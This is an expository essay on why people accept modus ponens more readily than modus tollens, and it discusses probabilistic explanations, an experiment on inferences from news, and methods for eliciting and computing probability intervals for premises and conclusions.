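People accept modus ponens more readily than modus tollens. Eva, Hartmann and Singmann, in *A New Probabilistic Explanation of the Modus Ponens–Modus Tollens Asymmetry*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments with abstract statements that found acceptance rates of 97% and 74%. Participants had to treat the premises as true, which makes both inferences certain. When the premises are uncertain, the gap is harder to justify, because modus tollens can guarantee a higher minimum probability for its conclusion. If each premise has probability 0.9, modus ponens from "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "it is raining" gives wet ground a probability of at least 0.81, while modus tollens from the same conditional and "the ground is not wet" gives no rain a probability of at least 0.89.

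One explanation, described in *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* (2012), is that people first picture only the case in which both parts of the conditional hold. That is enough for modus ponens, but modus tollens requires them to think of another case. Eva and colleagues propose that people treat an argument as new information and change their earlier beliefs as little as possible to accommodate it. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.8, and wet ground a probability of 0.9 with rain and 0.2 without. They then accept that rain always wets the ground, and move halfway towards certainty about the other premise. If that premise is that it rained, the probability of wet ground rises to 0.92. If it is that the ground is dry, the probability of no rain rises only to 0.64. Starting from a probability of 0.2 for rain, the same steps give 0.68 and 0.91, so the modus tollens conclusion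 becomes the more probable one.

The reversal makes the proposal testable, but the paper reports no new data. The proposal also explains how strongly one person should believe a conclusion, whereas the 97% and 74% are the shares of people who accept it.

In *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, van Rooij and Mirabile (2022) asked 159 participants to judge one of two kinds of inference. Half judged modus tollens problems. In one, Lucy's mother believes that if Lucy does well in her interview at the bank, she will be hired, and then hears that Lucy won't be hired. Participants judged whether she could conclude that Lucy did badly. The other half judged problems with a chain of two conditionals followed by the news that the first condition holds. Both inferences are valid in Adams's theory, but participants rejected them in between 70% and 87% of their answers. They rejected the corresponding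 inferences that end in an "if" statement, which are invalid in Adams's theory, at similar rates.

van Rooij and Mirabile conclude that inferences like these are invalid when the last premise is news. A reviewer of their paper suggested that people reject the argument because the news makes them give up a premise. The experiment can't decide between the two, since it didn't ask how confident participants still were in the premises. The reviewer's account fits the earlier example of dry ground, where the observation itself overturns the premise that rain wets the ground.

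The design may also have raised the rejection rate. Just before the news arrived, participants had to look for a reason why the earlier conclusion might not follow. "I do not know" counted as a rejection, although few people chose it. The question also did not let participants express degrees of confidence, so someone who thought Lucy had probably done badly could still answer "No".

### Which judgements to ask for and which to compute

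Someone who needs a probability interval for wet ground should ask people for the probabilities of the premises and calculate the conclusion from them. The questioner should ask plainly for the lowest and highest probability of rain, then for the lowest and highest probability of wet ground, supposing that it rains. "Supposing" avoids the doubts people have about an "if" statement whose parts seem unconnected. People misjudge negations and compound statements, so the questioner should subtract from 1 to get the probability of no rain, and calculate the probabilities of "rain and wind" and "not-R or W" instead of asking for them.

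Asking separately for the lowest and highest values matters because people often give a single number when they are allowed to. It is also better to ask several people than one, because answers vary even on familiar matters. In a pilot study for *Reasoning beyond clicks* (2025), 52 people rated how likely a phone is to ring if its owner receives a call. Their average rating was 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

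The gardener's own estimate for wet ground is still useful as a check. If the calculation gives [0.36, 0.98] and the gardener thinks 0.98 is far too high, the gardener may know something about rainless days that the premises leave out. An interviewer can then ask how often, at most, the ground gets wet without rain. If the gardener can't name such a fact, the computed interval should stand, because the experiments found that people's own intervals tend to be too narrow.

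When news arrives, such as the sight of dry ground, the questioner should ask for the conditional probabilities again before using them.

These experiments support calculating conclusions more strongly than they support trusting the premises. Participants either received the premise intervals or gave single numbers for their own beliefs, so the results can't show how accurate a gardener's [0.4, 0.6] for rain is. Comparing the gardener's past forecasts with a record of rainy days would test that directly.
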